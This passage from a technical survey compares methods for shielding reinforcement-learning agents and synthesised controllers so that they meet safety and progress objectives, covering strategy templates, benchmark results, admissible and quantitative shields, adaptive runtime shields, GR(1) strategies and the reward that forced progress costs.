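The agents also learned faster with a shield, partly because they survived long enough to find the reward. In the grid with traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield. With the shield, it could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps.

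The results for reaching the goal were much weaker in *Evade*, where the agent has to get to an exit while a faster robot chases it. A random agent reached the exit about 1% of the time without a shield and only 8% of the time with one. The theorem guarantees success with probability 1 but sets no limit on the number of steps, and an episode lasted at most 100. Carr and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the shield does not steer the agent towards the goal. They note that a designer can instead compute a shield for a finite-horizon specification, which does limit the number of steps.

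Another of their grid worlds shows how an agent can learn not to make progress. In *Avoid*, an agent that had to cross a grid without meeting patrolling robots learned to stay in a corner the patrols could not reach. It earned an average reward of −100, when the best possible was +991. A shield that only keeps the goal reachable would not prevent this. An agent that settles on such a policy and stops exploring is no longer fair, so the theorem does not apply to it.

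Both papers treat fairness as a mild assumption. Junges and colleagues write that a policy that randomises arbitrarily over all actions is fair, and that most reinforcement learning policies therefore are. Carr and colleagues give the example of a policy that takes every allowed action with positive probability. Such a policy is fair if it is fixed and its choice depends only on the belief support. It may not be fair if it changes as it learns, as with the robot that leaves *w* with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

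The shield also needs a more accurate model than a pure safety shield does. For safety alone, the model may include transitions that never happen, because they only make the shield more cautious. If the agent also has to reach a goal, the model's only route there may use a transition that doesn't exist, and then random choice will never get the agent to the goal. Carr and colleagues therefore require the model to contain exactly the transitions that are possible, although their probabilities may be wrong.

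Later work has moved from learning to planning. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses the same winning regions to restrict a planner that chooses its actions while it runs. An agent can stay in a productive region forever without reaching the goal, but the paper describes any agent that stays in one as guaranteed to reach it, and doesn't mention fairness. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds other moving agents, whose future positions the planner must predict. It computes new winning regions at every step, which cover only safety over a fixed number of future steps, so the shield no longer keeps the goal reachable.

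## Does it matter in practice that some winning strategies are left out?

Suppose a shield enforces the 2-loop strategy on the two-state robot, and a customer later wants the robot to repeatedly do a job that takes five uninterrupted loops. The robot could do this job and still keep charging, but the shield blocks the third loop. Critics of the answers above worry that, as in this example, none of the winning strategies a designer keeps will meet a later objective. Defenders reply that such cases are rare.

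If a needed strategy was left out, the designer can always return to the original specification, add the new objective and solve the whole game again. This takes more computation time, and the designer will miss the solution if they wrongly conclude that none exists. Most of the experiments on such omissions concern strategy templates, which Anand and colleagues designed for adding objectives one at a time.

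### How a conflict can hide a solution

The earlier graph with states *a* to *f* shows how this happens. One objective is to visit *b* only finitely often, and the other is a parity objective in which *b* has the highest priority, 2. The agent can meet both by looping at *a*, which has priority 0, but the template procedure of Anand and colleagues finds no solution. The mistake occurs in the template for the parity objective. The algorithm begins with the highest priority and finds that the agent can force a visit to *b* from every state. It then puts the edges that lead to *b* into a live-group and stops, without checking for ways to win with priority 0.

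The same failure can occur in the two-state graph. Let *w* have priority 0 and *c* priority 2, and add a second objective of visiting *c* only finitely often. Every play meets the parity objective, so a template with no conditions would be enough for it. But the algorithm returns the live-group {*w* → *c*}, which conflicts with the co-live edge *w* → *c* from the second objective. The procedure therefore reports that the robot cannot win, although the robot only has to loop at *w*.

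Conflicts can also depend on how a template is written. Phalakarn and colleagues give three templates that allow exactly the same plays but mark different edges as co-live. Suppose the robot can enter a cupboard only from the hall and leave it only to the hall. Marking the way in as co-live allows the same plays as marking the way out, since the robot uses the two edges either both infinitely often or both only finitely often. But if the way out is co-live, the robot has no unrestricted edge inside the cupboard, which counts as a conflict. Phalakarn and colleagues suggest that smaller templates may conflict less often, but leave open how to find them.

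Better templates could remove some of these failures, but probably not all of them. A *Streett* objective is a list of requirements of the form "if the play visits *P* infinitely often, it must also visit *Q* infinitely often". Each requirement is a parity objective with three priorities, so the template procedure handles the whole list in polynomial time. Solving Streett games is coNP-complete, so if P and NP differ, as is usually assumed, the procedure must miss part of the winning region in some of them.

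### The benchmarks behind the claim that failures are rare

Anand and colleagues tested their template tool, PeSTel, on games from SYNTCOMP, a competition for programs that synthesise controllers. They turned 200 of these games into Streett games and built more than 1,400 others by adding random parity objectives to existing parity games. They compared PeSTel with GenZiel, a complete solver that extends Zielonka's algorithm to several parity objectives.

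Every winning region that PeSTel produced in the two sets was complete. The table gives the mean times and the share of games in which PeSTel was faster.

| Games | Objectives | PeSTel | GenZiel | PeSTel faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Streett games | All at once | 343 ms | 64 ms | 74% |
| 1,400 games with random objectives | All at once | 60 ms | 47 ms | 93% |
| 1,400 games with random objectives | One by one | 91 ms | 208 ms | 97% |

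PeSTel was faster in most games but slower on average when all objectives arrived at once, because it took very long on a few games that the agent cannot win from any state. GenZiel detects this quickly, whereas PeSTel first works through most of the objectives separately. PeSTel also exceeded the ten-second limit on one game with all objectives at once and on two with objectives added one by one, while GenZiel always stayed within it.

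When objectives arrive one by one, PeSTel can keep its earlier templates, while GenZiel has to start again each time. Templates also have better worst-case bounds as the number of objectives grows. For five Streett requirements on a graph with *n* states, the bound for the template procedure grows like *n*⁵, while the bound for GenZiel contains *n*¹⁰.

The results on speed are convincing for this kind of game, but the results on completeness are harder to interpret, because in many games the procedure cannot miss a winning state. If the combined template has no conflict, it wins from every state that lies in all the separate winning regions, and no method can do better. If the agent cannot win from any state, there are no winning states to miss. Only games with both a conflict and a non-empty winning region test completeness, and Anand and colleagues do not say how many of the 1,600 games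 were of this kind.

Incomplete methods do seem to fail on some of the games. Three partial solvers from earlier work failed to find the full winning region in 28, 27 and 2 of the games with random objectives, although Anand and colleagues could not rule out programming errors as the cause.

The random objectives are another weakness. The generator spreads the priorities evenly over a random half of the states and assigns the rest at random, so a state's priority is unrelated to what the state represents. An engineer's second requirement is likely to concern the same charger, door or laboratory as the first, much as both objectives in the constructed failure depended on how often the agent visits *b*. Requirements written by people could therefore conflict more often than random ones, or less often if the writers take care to keep them compatible.

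### Where failures did appear

Later experiments found incomplete winning regions in games that were not specially constructed. *Quantitative Strategy Templates* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) extends templates to games in which every move gains or uses energy. Each edge gets a minimum energy level, and the agent may take the edge whenever it has at least that much. For *mean-payoff* objectives, which require the long-run average gain to be at least zero, these templates capture every winning strategy with finite memory.

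They combined these templates with co-Büchi templates on 245 game graphs derived from SYNTCOMP, randomly choosing the states to avoid. A complete solver computed the true winning regions.

| States to avoid | Games with part of the winning region missing | Share of games |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 4% |
| 50% | 30 | 12% |
| 75% | 28 | 11% |

Anand and colleagues write that their tool finds the full region in over 90% of the games. The rate is that high across the three settings combined, but not in the second or third alone. Failures were more likely in games that needed more rounds of conflict resolution, though most games needed few.

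One cause is that the tool resolves conflicts too strictly. Suppose a robot loses one unit of energy for each step it stays in its room. A laboratory separates it from a second room, where it can stay without losing energy. The robot must visit the laboratory only finitely often and keep its average energy change at zero or above. It can do both by crossing the laboratory once. But the co-Büchi template marks the edge into the laboratory as co-live, since the robot could avoid the laboratory by staying where it is, and the energy template favours the same edge because taking it requires the least energy. The tool treats this as a conflict and forbids the edge. The robot is then stuck in a room where it keeps losing energy, so the tool classifies that room as losing.

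These failure rates may not apply to parity games, because the 2023 procedure is less strict and still allows finitely many visits to a state with a conflict. They do show that a template can capture almost every winning strategy for one objective and still combine badly with a template for another. But when the experimenters added five co-Büchi objectives one at a time, the tool was about 10,000 times faster than the complete solver on the most complex games, though it could be slower on simple ones.

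Conflicts were even more frequent in games with simultaneous moves. Anand and colleagues converted 171 SYNTCOMP games into concurrent ones and studied conflicts in four of them, which had 26 to 55 states each. They added one, two or three random objectives to an existing one, with goal or bad sets covering between 10% and 90% of the states, and drew 100 random samples for each setting. Adding one Büchi objective to another caused a conflict in up to 36% of the samples. The rate rose with more objectives and with co-Büchi objectives, and most conflicts occurred when the sets covered 60% to 80% of the states.

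The paper calls conflicts "rare in practice", which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 36%. But a conflict does not prove that a solution exists, and the experiment had no complete solver for comparison, so the conflict rate is only an upper limit on how often the method missed a solution. Four small games are also too few to say much about concurrent games in general. The tool was often orders of magnitude slower than PeSTel on the corresponding games with alternating moves, partly because concurrent games are harder to solve and partly because it is written in Python rather than C++.

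### Broken edges and changing opponents

When a permanent fault removes an edge, the only harm from an omitted strategy is lost time. If removing the edge creates a conflict in the old template, the designer solves the game again, and for a single parity objective this always finds the full winning region.

In the earlier game with states *a*, *b*, *a′* and *d*, for example, the template has a live-group containing *a* → *d* and *a′* → *d*, and it leaves out the strategy that always goes from *a* to *b* and from *a′* to *d*. If *a* → *d* becomes unavailable, the template has a conflict at *a*. Recomputing the template on the remaining graph then gives live-groups for *a′* → *d* and *a* → *b*, and the omitted strategy follows both.

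Anand and colleagues tested how often this second computation is necessary by removing random edges from more than 200 parity games. Most games had no conflict even with 30% of the edges gone, and the conflicts that did occur affected very few states. An engineer could protect those states with extra hardware.

Real faults are unlikely to be this scattered. A broken motor may disable every left turn at once, whereas removing edges at random often leaves a state with another usable edge. Temporary faults are also harder to handle than permanent ones. If the agent lacks a reliable edge at some state, the guarantee for templates no longer applies, and Anand and colleagues leave the necessary recomputation to future work. Their tool can only identify the vulnerable states in advance.

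Another experiment measured what an agent gains from the strategies that a template does include. In the concurrent game with two robots, the first robot's objective is to enter a green cell alone. When it chose both directions with equal probability, it generally needed about three steps. Anand and colleagues then let it observe its opponent and shift probability towards the direction more likely to succeed, without violating the template. Over 10,000 simulations for each setting, this noticeably reduced the number of steps against some opponents. The opponents moved clockwise with a fixed probability, which makes their behaviour easy to learn. But the template guarantees success with probability 1 against any opponent, so the robot can adapt without risking its objective, even if it misjudges the opponent.

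### A test that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would start from specifications that engineers wrote as lists of requirements and add the requirements one at a time, in several orders. A complete solver would compute the true winning region after each addition. The experimenters would report separately on games that have both a conflict and a non-empty winning region, including how often the template tool loses the initial state. To test faults, they would disable all the edges that depend on one component.

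The comparison should also include most general controllers, which Anand and colleagues could not test for lack of an implementation.

Finally, the experiment should measure how long it takes to fall back on a complete solver. Any winning region that the template tool returns is correct, even if it is incomplete, so the designer needs a complete solver only when the starting state is missing from that region. In the 2023 benchmarks, this fallback would often have been fast, because GenZiel quickly identified the games that the agent cannot win from any state. Where a complete solver is fast enough, the designer can still find a solution that the template tool omits, with some extra computing time. In the hardest mean-payoff games, where the complete solver was about 10,000 times slower, the designer may have to accept the risk of missing a solution.

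## When should a shield override the agent to force progress?

A shield that guarantees regular charging has to block the loop at some point, even though one more loop would do no harm. The designer therefore needs some other reason for choosing when to intervene, such as a deadline, a preference for speed, a cost, or the time the agent has already spent putting off its task.

### Deadlines and quick recovery

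If the specification sets a deadline for progress, the shield can wait until the last moment at which the deadline can still be met. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) studies a drone that takes its commands from a human operator and a planning program. When its battery is low, the drone must reach its landing site within 10 steps. When a ground sensor reports a possible target, the drone must visit a suitable location within 7 steps. Both rules demand progress, but the deadlines turn them into safety requirements, so a largest winning strategy exists. If the battery runs low while the drone is circling four steps from its landing site, the shield can let it circle for six more steps before sending it home.

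Overriding one command can force the shield to override later ones. Another rule requires the drone to leave a restricted zone within two steps. If the planner orders it to stay longer, the shield sends it to a neighbouring location, but the planner keeps issuing commands as if the drone were still in the zone. The drone may be unable to carry them out from its actual position, so the shield has to keep overriding them. A *k-stabilising* shield must stop deviating from the planner's commands within *k* steps of a wrong command. No such shield exists for the drone, because some sequences of commands keep the actual and assumed positions apart forever.

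Humphrey and colleagues therefore propose *admissible* shields, which end each deviation as soon as they can:

1. They solve a safety game and keep its largest winning strategy. This enforces the rules and lets the shield interfere only after a wrong command.
2. Among the remaining moves, they set up a Büchi game in which the shield must finish recovering infinitely often.
3. Where the shield can force this, it takes the fewest steps possible in the worst case. Elsewhere, it picks moves that would end the deviation soonest if the planner happened to cooperate.

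The Büchi objective here concerns the shield's interference, not the drone's progress on its mission. But a designer could use speed to choose a strategy in any Büchi game. From each winning state, the agent can force the next visit to the goal within some smallest number of moves, but there is often no largest number it may take. For the robot with a charger, the 0-loop strategy is the fastest. Speed is a sensible criterion when nobody benefits from delay, as with the drone's deviations, but a robot that earns its reward between visits needs a different one.

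### Putting a price on interference

A *quantitative* shield minimises a cost instead of enforcing a rule. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) uses two costs. One measures performance, such as how unevenly cars queue at a junction, and the other is 1 whenever the shield changes the controller's command. The shield minimises the long-run average of their weighted sum, using weights chosen by the designer.

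Suppose the two-state robot's controller always chooses to loop. Every step at *w* has a waiting cost of 1 with weight 0.01, and every forced trip to the charger has an interference cost of 1 with weight 0.99. The average cost is 0.01 if the shield never intervenes and (0.01*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2) if it enforces the *k*-loop strategy. The second is higher for every *k*, so the best shield never intervenes. If the weight on waiting is above 1/2, the best shield forces the robot to charge every time. No weight makes a limit between these two extremes the only best choice.

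To get such a limit, the designer can make the waiting cost grow, so that the *i*-th step at *w* since the last charge costs *i*. The *k*-loop strategy then has an average cost of

0.01 × (*k* + 1)/2 + 0.99/(*k* + 2),

which is lowest at *k* = 12. The designer has replaced the choice of *k* with a choice of weights, which may be easier to justify if waiting and interference have real prices.

But the costs alone do not guarantee progress. To keep the model finite, Pranger and colleagues cap quantities such as the length of a queue. Suppose the designer caps the waiting cost at 13. Never intervening then costs 0.13 per step, slightly less than the 0.136 of the 12-loop strategy, so the best shield for this model lets the robot loop forever. Pranger and colleagues extend their model when the system reaches states beyond the cap. This would correct the mistake, but only after the robot had waited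 too long.

Pranger and colleagues also changed how the shield models the controller. An earlier quantitative method treated the controller as an opponent, so the shield had to prepare for the worst commands it could receive. They instead estimate from observation how the controller and the environment behave, and recompute the shield at regular intervals. This can greatly change when the shield intervenes. If the robot's controller chooses the charger with probability 0.3 at each step, the best shield with the same growing cost intervenes after 31 loops instead of 12, because the robot will probably go to the charger by itself before then.

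### Learning within a fixed limit

A shield that interrupts a trained policy may do so at an inconvenient moment. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, avoid this by restricting the agent's moves before it learns. They compute a permissive strategy in the sense of Bernet and colleagues, build its memory into the game, and delete every move it forbids. Every strategy in the remaining game wins, so a learning algorithm can maximize reward without considering the specification. If the permissive strategy uses a counter, the agent observes it and can learn to visit the goal early when doing so loses less reward.

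For safety specifications of a simple form, the method keeps every winning strategy and converges to the best one. For other specifications, the result depends on which strategies the designer left out, and a best winning strategy may not exist. Wen and colleagues show this with a game much like the two-state robot, in which the agent earns 10 for every step before it moves to its goal. No winning strategy is optimal in this game, with or without memory, because the agent could always earn more by waiting one more step. Wen and colleagues instead conclude that an optimal winning strategy needs infinite memory.

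One experiment tested several limits in a 3 × 3 grid where the agent must avoid another robot and visit one of two corners infinitely often. The agent earns 1 whenever it is diagonal to the other robot. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total discounted reward is at most 10. One version used a memoryless permissive strategy, and the others used a counter to limit the number of moves between visits to a corner.

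| Limit on the counter | Highest learned reward | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| None (memoryless strategy) | 5.74 | 10 s |
| 4 | 8.09 | 10 s |
| 6 | 8.87 | 16 s |
| 8 | 9.24 | 27 s |
| 10 | 9.46 | 42 s |
| 14 | 9.70 | 84 s |
| 20 | 9.86 | 276 s |

With a limit of *n*, the agent earns 10 − 0.9ⁿ/(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is what it would earn by collecting the reward on all but one of every *n* moves. The memoryless result fits the same formula with *n* = 2. The agent therefore loses one reward each time it is forced to visit a corner, and a longer limit makes these losses rarer and later.

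The designer has a practical reason to stop raising the limit. Raising it from 4 to 6 adds 0.77 to the reward, while raising it from 14 to 20 adds only 0.16 and more than triples the learning time. The drawback is that the agent has to learn again whenever the designer changes the limit or the specification.

### Raising the pressure gradually

In *Follow the STARs*, Anand and colleagues shield a finished policy and increase the interference the longer the agent neglects an obligation. A STAR, short for Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shield, combines a strategy template with the policy's own probabilities. It has two settings, an *enforcement parameter* *γ* (unrelated to the discount factor) and a *threshold* *θ*. Each time the agent has to act, the shield adjusts the probabilities as follows:

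1. It sets the probability of every unsafe action to 0.
2. From the probability of each co-live action, it subtracts *γ* times the number of times the agent has taken that action so far.
3. To the probability of each action in a live-group, it adds *γ* times the number of visits to the group's source states since the agent last took an action from the group.
4. It replaces negative values with 0 and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
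5. It sets every probability of at most *θ* to 0 and rescales again.

The counter for a live-group resets to zero when the agent takes an action from the group, while the counter for a co-live action never resets. Because the shield subtracts a fixed amount each time, the probability of a co-live action eventually reaches 0. This avoids the flaw in the extraction rule of Phalakarn and colleagues, whose weights shrink but never reach 0. The threshold must be lower than 1 divided by the number of available actions, or the last step could remove all of them.

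For the two-state robot, the template is the live-group {*w* → *c*}. Suppose the policy loops with probability 0.99 and goes to the charger with probability 0.01, and let *γ* = 0.01 and *θ* = 0.1. After *n* loops, the adjusted values before rescaling are 0.99 for the loop and 0.01 + 0.01*n* for the charger. Rescaling gives the charger a probability of (0.01 + 0.01*n*)/(1 + 0.01*n*), unless the threshold removes one of the two moves.

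| Loops since the last charge | Probability of going to the charger |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.108 |
| 20 | 0.175 |
| 100 | 0.505 |
| 889 | 0.900 |
| 890 or more | 1 |

At 890 loops, the probability of looping falls to the threshold of 0.1, so the shield blocks the loop and the robot has to charge. But for the robot's first 11 choices after a charge, the probability of choosing the charger is at most 0.1, so the shield blocks the charger and forces 11 loops. The designer can avoid this by lowering the threshold to *θ* = 0.005, which makes the charger available from the start, but then the shield blocks the loop only after 19,700 loops.

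The robot almost never gets near the final cut-off. It makes about 17 loops on average before charging, compared with 99 without the shield, and the chance that it makes 100 in a row is about 1 in 10¹⁷. The rising probability determines how the robot usually behaves, and the cut-off ensures that every play meets the objective.

The shielded robot can make any number of loops from 11 to 890 between visits to the charger. So once the designer has fixed *γ* and *θ*, the STAR enforces an ordinary multi-strategy, and another winning multi-strategy always allows more. The STAR improves on the 890-loop strategy by steering the robot towards the charger long before the limit. An operator can also change *γ* while the robot runs, such as by raising it when the battery is nearly empty.

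### What the theorems on STARs guarantee

Anand and colleagues prove that a shielded policy always follows its template, assuming that the original policy gives every action a positive probability and that the template has no conflicts. So if the template is winning and the play starts in the winning region, the policy meets the objective. It does so on every play if the template treats chance as an opponent, and with probability 1 if it relies on chance.

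The proof also assumes a fixed, positive *γ*. An operator who kept lowering *γ* could defeat the shield. If *γ* were 0.01/*n* after *n* loops, for example, the charger's probability would stay at about 0.02. With *θ* = 0.1, the shield would block the charger forever.

Minimal interference is harder to define for live-groups than for safety. A safety shield should block an action only if a violation might otherwise become unavoidable, but a live-group has no such point. Anand and colleagues prove two other results instead.

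For any length *l* and any *ε* > 0, the designer can choose *γ* and *θ* so that the shield lowers the probability of each history of length *l* by less than *ε*, provided that the history contains no unsafe actions. The original statement requires only that the history can still continue to a winning play, but the proof doesn't work under this weaker condition. Suppose the robot can also take a shortcut that leads to the charger with probability 1/2 and otherwise traps it forever. A history in which the shortcut succeeds can continue to a winning play, but the shield gives it probability 0 for every *γ* because the shortcut is an unsafe action.

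The other result concerns the whole infinite play. At each step, Anand and colleagues measure how far the shielded probabilities differ from the original ones and multiply the difference by a bounded cost that may depend on the history. If the template contains only live-groups, the designer can make the expected long-run average of these products as small as desired. The result cannot cover unsafe or co-live actions, because the shield may have to block them permanently even if the policy keeps choosing them. Under further conditions, the designer can also make the loss of reward arbitrarily small.

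In both results, the interference can approach zero but not reach it. With a smaller *γ*, the shield interferes less and the robot can wait longer, so choosing *γ* is another way of choosing *k*.

Anand and colleagues also refer to the "maximally permissive characteristics" of STARs, but they do not prove that a STAR or its template is the largest of its kind. Templates can leave out winning strategies, such as the detour through *b* in the earlier game with the live-group {*a* → *d*}. If the environment always sends the agent from *b* to its goal *d*, the counter for the live-group keeps growing, and the shield eventually forces the agent to use the direct edge, even though the agent was already visiting its goal in every round.

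### Winning by obstructing the environment

A shield that forces progress can also make the agent satisfy its specification in an unintended way. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot in a flat with several doors. Under its GR(1) specification, the robot must keep visiting every room (the guarantees) if every door keeps opening (the assumptions). The robot can satisfy this specification without cleaning anything by standing next to a door so that the door can never open. A shield that enforces an arbitrary winning strategy might force the robot to do this.

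A *graceful* strategy rules this out. It wins, and after every history it allows, the environment can still satisfy all the assumptions infinitely often. Earlier work on GR(1) games introduced the same idea under the name "environmentally friendly" strategies.

But a graceful robot may still give up too easily. Suppose it waits outside the first door until that door opens, cleans the room, and then does the same at the next door. This strategy wins and obstructs nobody. If the first door jams, however, the robot waits there forever and the other rooms stay dirty. This still satisfies the specification because one of the assumptions has failed.

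*Robust* strategies address this problem by meeting as many guarantees as possible when some assumptions fail. Krishna and colleagues show that the direct method for computing a graceful and robust strategy takes doubly exponential time in the number of assumptions and guarantees. This method also treats the environment as an opponent, which could open each door only when the robot is far away.

### Learning which assumptions hold

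Krishna and colleagues reduce the amount of computation to a single exponential by leaving part of the decision until the agent is running. Before deployment, they compute a library with one strategy for each set of assumptions that might hold. Each strategy is graceful and meets as many guarantees as possible when the assumptions in its set, and no others, keep coming true. For a flat with ten doors, the library has 1,024 strategies.

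At runtime, a monitor for each assumption keeps a score *w*, which starts at 1, and a decay rate *α*:

- When the assumption comes true, the monitor sets *w* back to 1 and multiplies *α* by a fixed number *λ* < 1.
- At every other step, it multiplies *w* by 1 − *α*.

If a door stops opening, its score falls towards 0. If it keeps opening at bounded intervals, the score approaches 1, because each opening slows the later decay. The monitor therefore gives a changing estimate instead of a verdict.

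At each step *t*, the agent uses these scores to choose a strategy at random from the library. For a non-empty set *B* of assumptions, let *x* be the lowest score in *B* minus the larger of 1/ln(3 + *t*) and the highest score outside *B*. The 1/ln(3 + *t*) term keeps the agent from committing too early. The strategy for *B* gets the weight (1 + *x*)/(1 − *x*), and the agent picks each strategy with probability proportional to its weight. A separate monitor covers the case where no assumption holds.

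Suppose one of two doors works and has a score of 1, while the other is jammed and its score has fallen to 0.1. After 1,000 steps, the agent uses the strategy for the working door alone about 93% of the time and the strategy for both doors about 7% of the time. The lower limit of 1/ln(3 + *t*) falls slowly, so even after a million steps the agent uses the correct strategy only about 97% of the time.

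Krishna and colleagues prove that this probability tends to 1. With probability 1, the agent eventually meets as many guarantees as a graceful strategy can in the part of the game where it ends up. The comparison is limited to that part because the agent may make an irreversible mistake before it learns which assumptions hold.

They also consider a simpler method without monitors, in which the agent tries its options in turn for longer and longer periods. Eventually the periods are long enough for the correct option to succeed. But the agent also spends longer and longer on the wrong options, so its successes become rarer, as do the charging visits in a strategy whose delays keep growing.

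The proof relies on two conditions on the environment. The same assumptions must keep coming true whichever graceful strategy the agent follows, and they must do so at bounded intervals. A helpful resident who opens a door only when the robot is waiting outside it would violate the first condition. The robot might stop going to that door because it never opens, and the door would never open because the robot no longer goes there.

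A monitor can also be slow to detect a fault in a door that used to work well. With a starting decay rate of 0.1 and *λ* = 0.5, the score takes about 220 steps to halve after a door has opened five times, but about 7 million steps after it has opened 20 times. Choosing *λ* closer to 1 shortens this delay, but the score of a working door then takes more openings to settle near 1.

On benchmarks from earlier work, the prototype, Grace, was faster than the direct method once the number of assumptions and guarantees grew, and it finished on problems where the direct method ran out of time. In theory, the agent may need exponentially many steps to identify which assumptions hold, but it adapted within a few hundred steps in all the benchmarks.

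## How much reward does forced progress cost a learning agent?

In the two-state example, each trip to the charger takes two moves that earn no reward, while looping twice instead would have earned 2. If the robot spends a fraction *f* of its steps at *c*, its average reward per step is therefore 1 − 2*f*, however it spaces its visits.

Under the *k*-loop strategy, the robot earns most by making all *k* loops in every round, for an average of *k*/(*k* + 2), compared with 1 if it never charged. Keeping the loss to 1% takes *k* = 198. If the delays grow from round to round, the average tends to 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same example, except that its agent can also stay in the goal state.

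With discounting, the robot keeps a share (1 − *λ*ᵏ)/(1 − *λ*^(*k*+2)) of the unrestricted value, where *λ* is the discount factor. (The letter *γ* stands for the enforcement parameter of a STAR in this section.)

| *k* | Share of average reward kept | Share of discounted reward kept, *λ* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.7% |
| 10 | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 99.9999% |

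*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) considers an agent that repeatedly chooses between a letter worth 1 and a letter worth 0, and must choose the 0 infinitely often. It proves that, as in the game of Wen and colleagues, no winning strategy keeps the full discounted value, even with infinite memory, because waiting longer before choosing the 0 always earns more. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) describes a robot that pays a decontamination fee after each visit to a dirty laboratory. If the visits earned nothing, this robot would have no best strategy either.

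Discounting gives little weight to late losses, just as it does to late penalties. A strategy that loops 1,000 times and then charges at every opportunity keeps over 99.99% of the discounted value at *λ* = 0.99, but its average reward is 0.

### What a small *γ* can guarantee

The *k*-loop figures are for an agent that acts optimally within its limit. A STAR instead modifies a finished policy by raising the probability of neglected actions over time, so the reward lost also depends on that policy. Suppose the robot's policy loops with probability 0.99 and the threshold *θ* is 0.005.

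| *γ* | Average loops before charging | Share of steps at the charger | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 99 | 1.0% | 0.98 |
| 0.0001 | 65 | 1.5% | 0.97 |
| 0.001 | 31 | 3.0% | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 16% | 0.68 |

Anand and colleagues prove that the loss can be made arbitrarily small in two settings. For *discounted* reward, if every state is winning, then for any *ε* > 0 there are values of *γ* and *θ* for which the shielded policy earns at most *ε* less than the original. To prove this, they pick a number of steps after which the remaining rewards are worth less than *ε*/2, then choose *γ* and *θ* small enough that the shield barely changes the probabilities of histories of that length.

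If some states are losing, the shield has to block the moves that lead to them, and the policy may have earned its reward in those states. Anand and colleagues suggest training the policy with an ordinary safety shield that keeps it inside the winning region. The theorem then limits how much more reward the policy loses when it is forced to make progress, but any loss from staying inside the region remains.

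For *average* reward and a Büchi objective, the states must also form a single *strongly connected component*, meaning that each state can be reached from every other. The loss is then at most a constant times the shield's average change to the action probabilities. The constant exists because the agent can return from any detour, which limits how much a single change of action can affect total reward. In the two-state example, an unwanted trip to the charger reduces total reward by 2.

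Both theorems compare the shielded policy with one that gives every action a positive probability. A designer who starts from a deterministic policy must first add a little randomness, and this alone can greatly reduce the reward. Suppose *c* also had a loop with zero reward, and a policy had learned to loop at *w* but never learned what to do at *c*. If it also loops at *c*, and the designer adds a 1% chance of the other move in both states, the robot spends half its time in each. Its average reward falls from 1 to about 0.5 before any shield intervenes. To avoid such a loss, the original policy has to be good from every state, including those it would never have visited.

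For parity objectives, the average-reward theorem requires a *good* component, in which the agent can get from every state with an odd priority to a higher even priority without leaving the component. As Anand and colleagues acknowledge, a fixed policy that gives every action positive probability already meets the objective with probability 1 in such a component. The shield makes visits to the higher even priorities more frequent and, if it treats chance as an opponent, guarantees that every play meets the objective.

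They also prove that raising *γ* increases the guaranteed frequency of visits to the goal. For small *γ*, this guarantee is very loose. With *γ* = 0.01 and *θ* = 0.005, the two-state robot charges after 12 loops on average, but the guarantee allows nearly 20,000. The allowed gap between visits also grows exponentially with the number of layers of states between the agent and its goal.

### When the cost is total

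The conditions on the graph are necessary. Suppose the edge from *c* back to *w* is replaced by a loop at *c* that earns nothing. To visit *c* infinitely often, the robot must eventually move there and stay. Its average reward is then 0, whatever shield it uses, while a robot that stays at *w* earns 1. The theorem for average reward does not apply here, because no path leads from *c* to *w*. The theorem for discounted reward still applies, because both states are winning, and a robot that first works for *n* steps loses only a share *λ*ⁿ of the discounted value.

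A strongly connected graph is not enough for other objectives. Suppose *c* is the laboratory in the original graph, the robot may visit it only finitely often, and each visit earns 1. Without the restriction, the robot would alternate between *w* and *c* and average 1/2, but every winning play averages 0. The component is not good because its highest priority, which is the laboratory's, is odd.

### The best average under a hard constraint

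A STAR doesn't require the reward to be known. If the designer knows the rewards and the transition probabilities, an algorithm can compute the most that any strategy could earn while meeting the objective. Almagor, Kupferman and Velner (2016) do this for costs instead of rewards in *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis*. They look for the lowest expected average cost among strategies that satisfy a parity objective on every play.

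Their method relies on *end components*, sets of states in which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other with positive probability. With probability 1, a play eventually settles in an end component and keeps visiting all its states. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Remove every state from which the agent cannot win on every play.
2. Find the largest end components whose highest priority is even, and compute the lowest average cost in each, ignoring the parity objective.
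3. Find the strategy that settles in the cheapest of these components it can reach, treating all other components as more expensive than any real cost.

The second step can ignore the objective because the agent can visit the highest priority ever more rarely, as in the optimal strategies for mean-payoff parity games. So with unlimited memory, a parity objective affects the average reward only by excluding some of the components where the agent could settle. In the example with the one-way edge, it excludes the loop at *w* and leaves only the loop at *c*, which gives no reward.

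When the game involves chance, there may be no strategy that achieves the best value, and strategies with finite memory can do much worse than those with infinite memory. Almagor and colleagues prove this with a game that can be read as follows. A robot receives a penalty of 1 per step while it works. Its charger is behind a gate that opens with probability 1/2 on each attempt, and each visit to the charger carries a penalty of 10. The robot can also switch permanently to a backup supply, which meets the objective but carries a penalty of 10 per step.

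The gate might never open, so to win on every play, the robot must eventually stop trying it and switch to the backup. A finite-memory strategy gives up after at most a fixed number *N* of failures, so in each round it gives up with probability at least 1/2^*N*. It therefore gives up eventually with probability 1, and its average cost is 10. With infinite memory, the robot can allow *m* + 1 failures in the first round, *m* + 2 in the second, and so on, while working longer between visits. The total probability of ever giving up is then at most 1/2^*m*, and for *m* = 10 the expected average cost is below 1.01. A larger *m* is always better, so there is no optimum.

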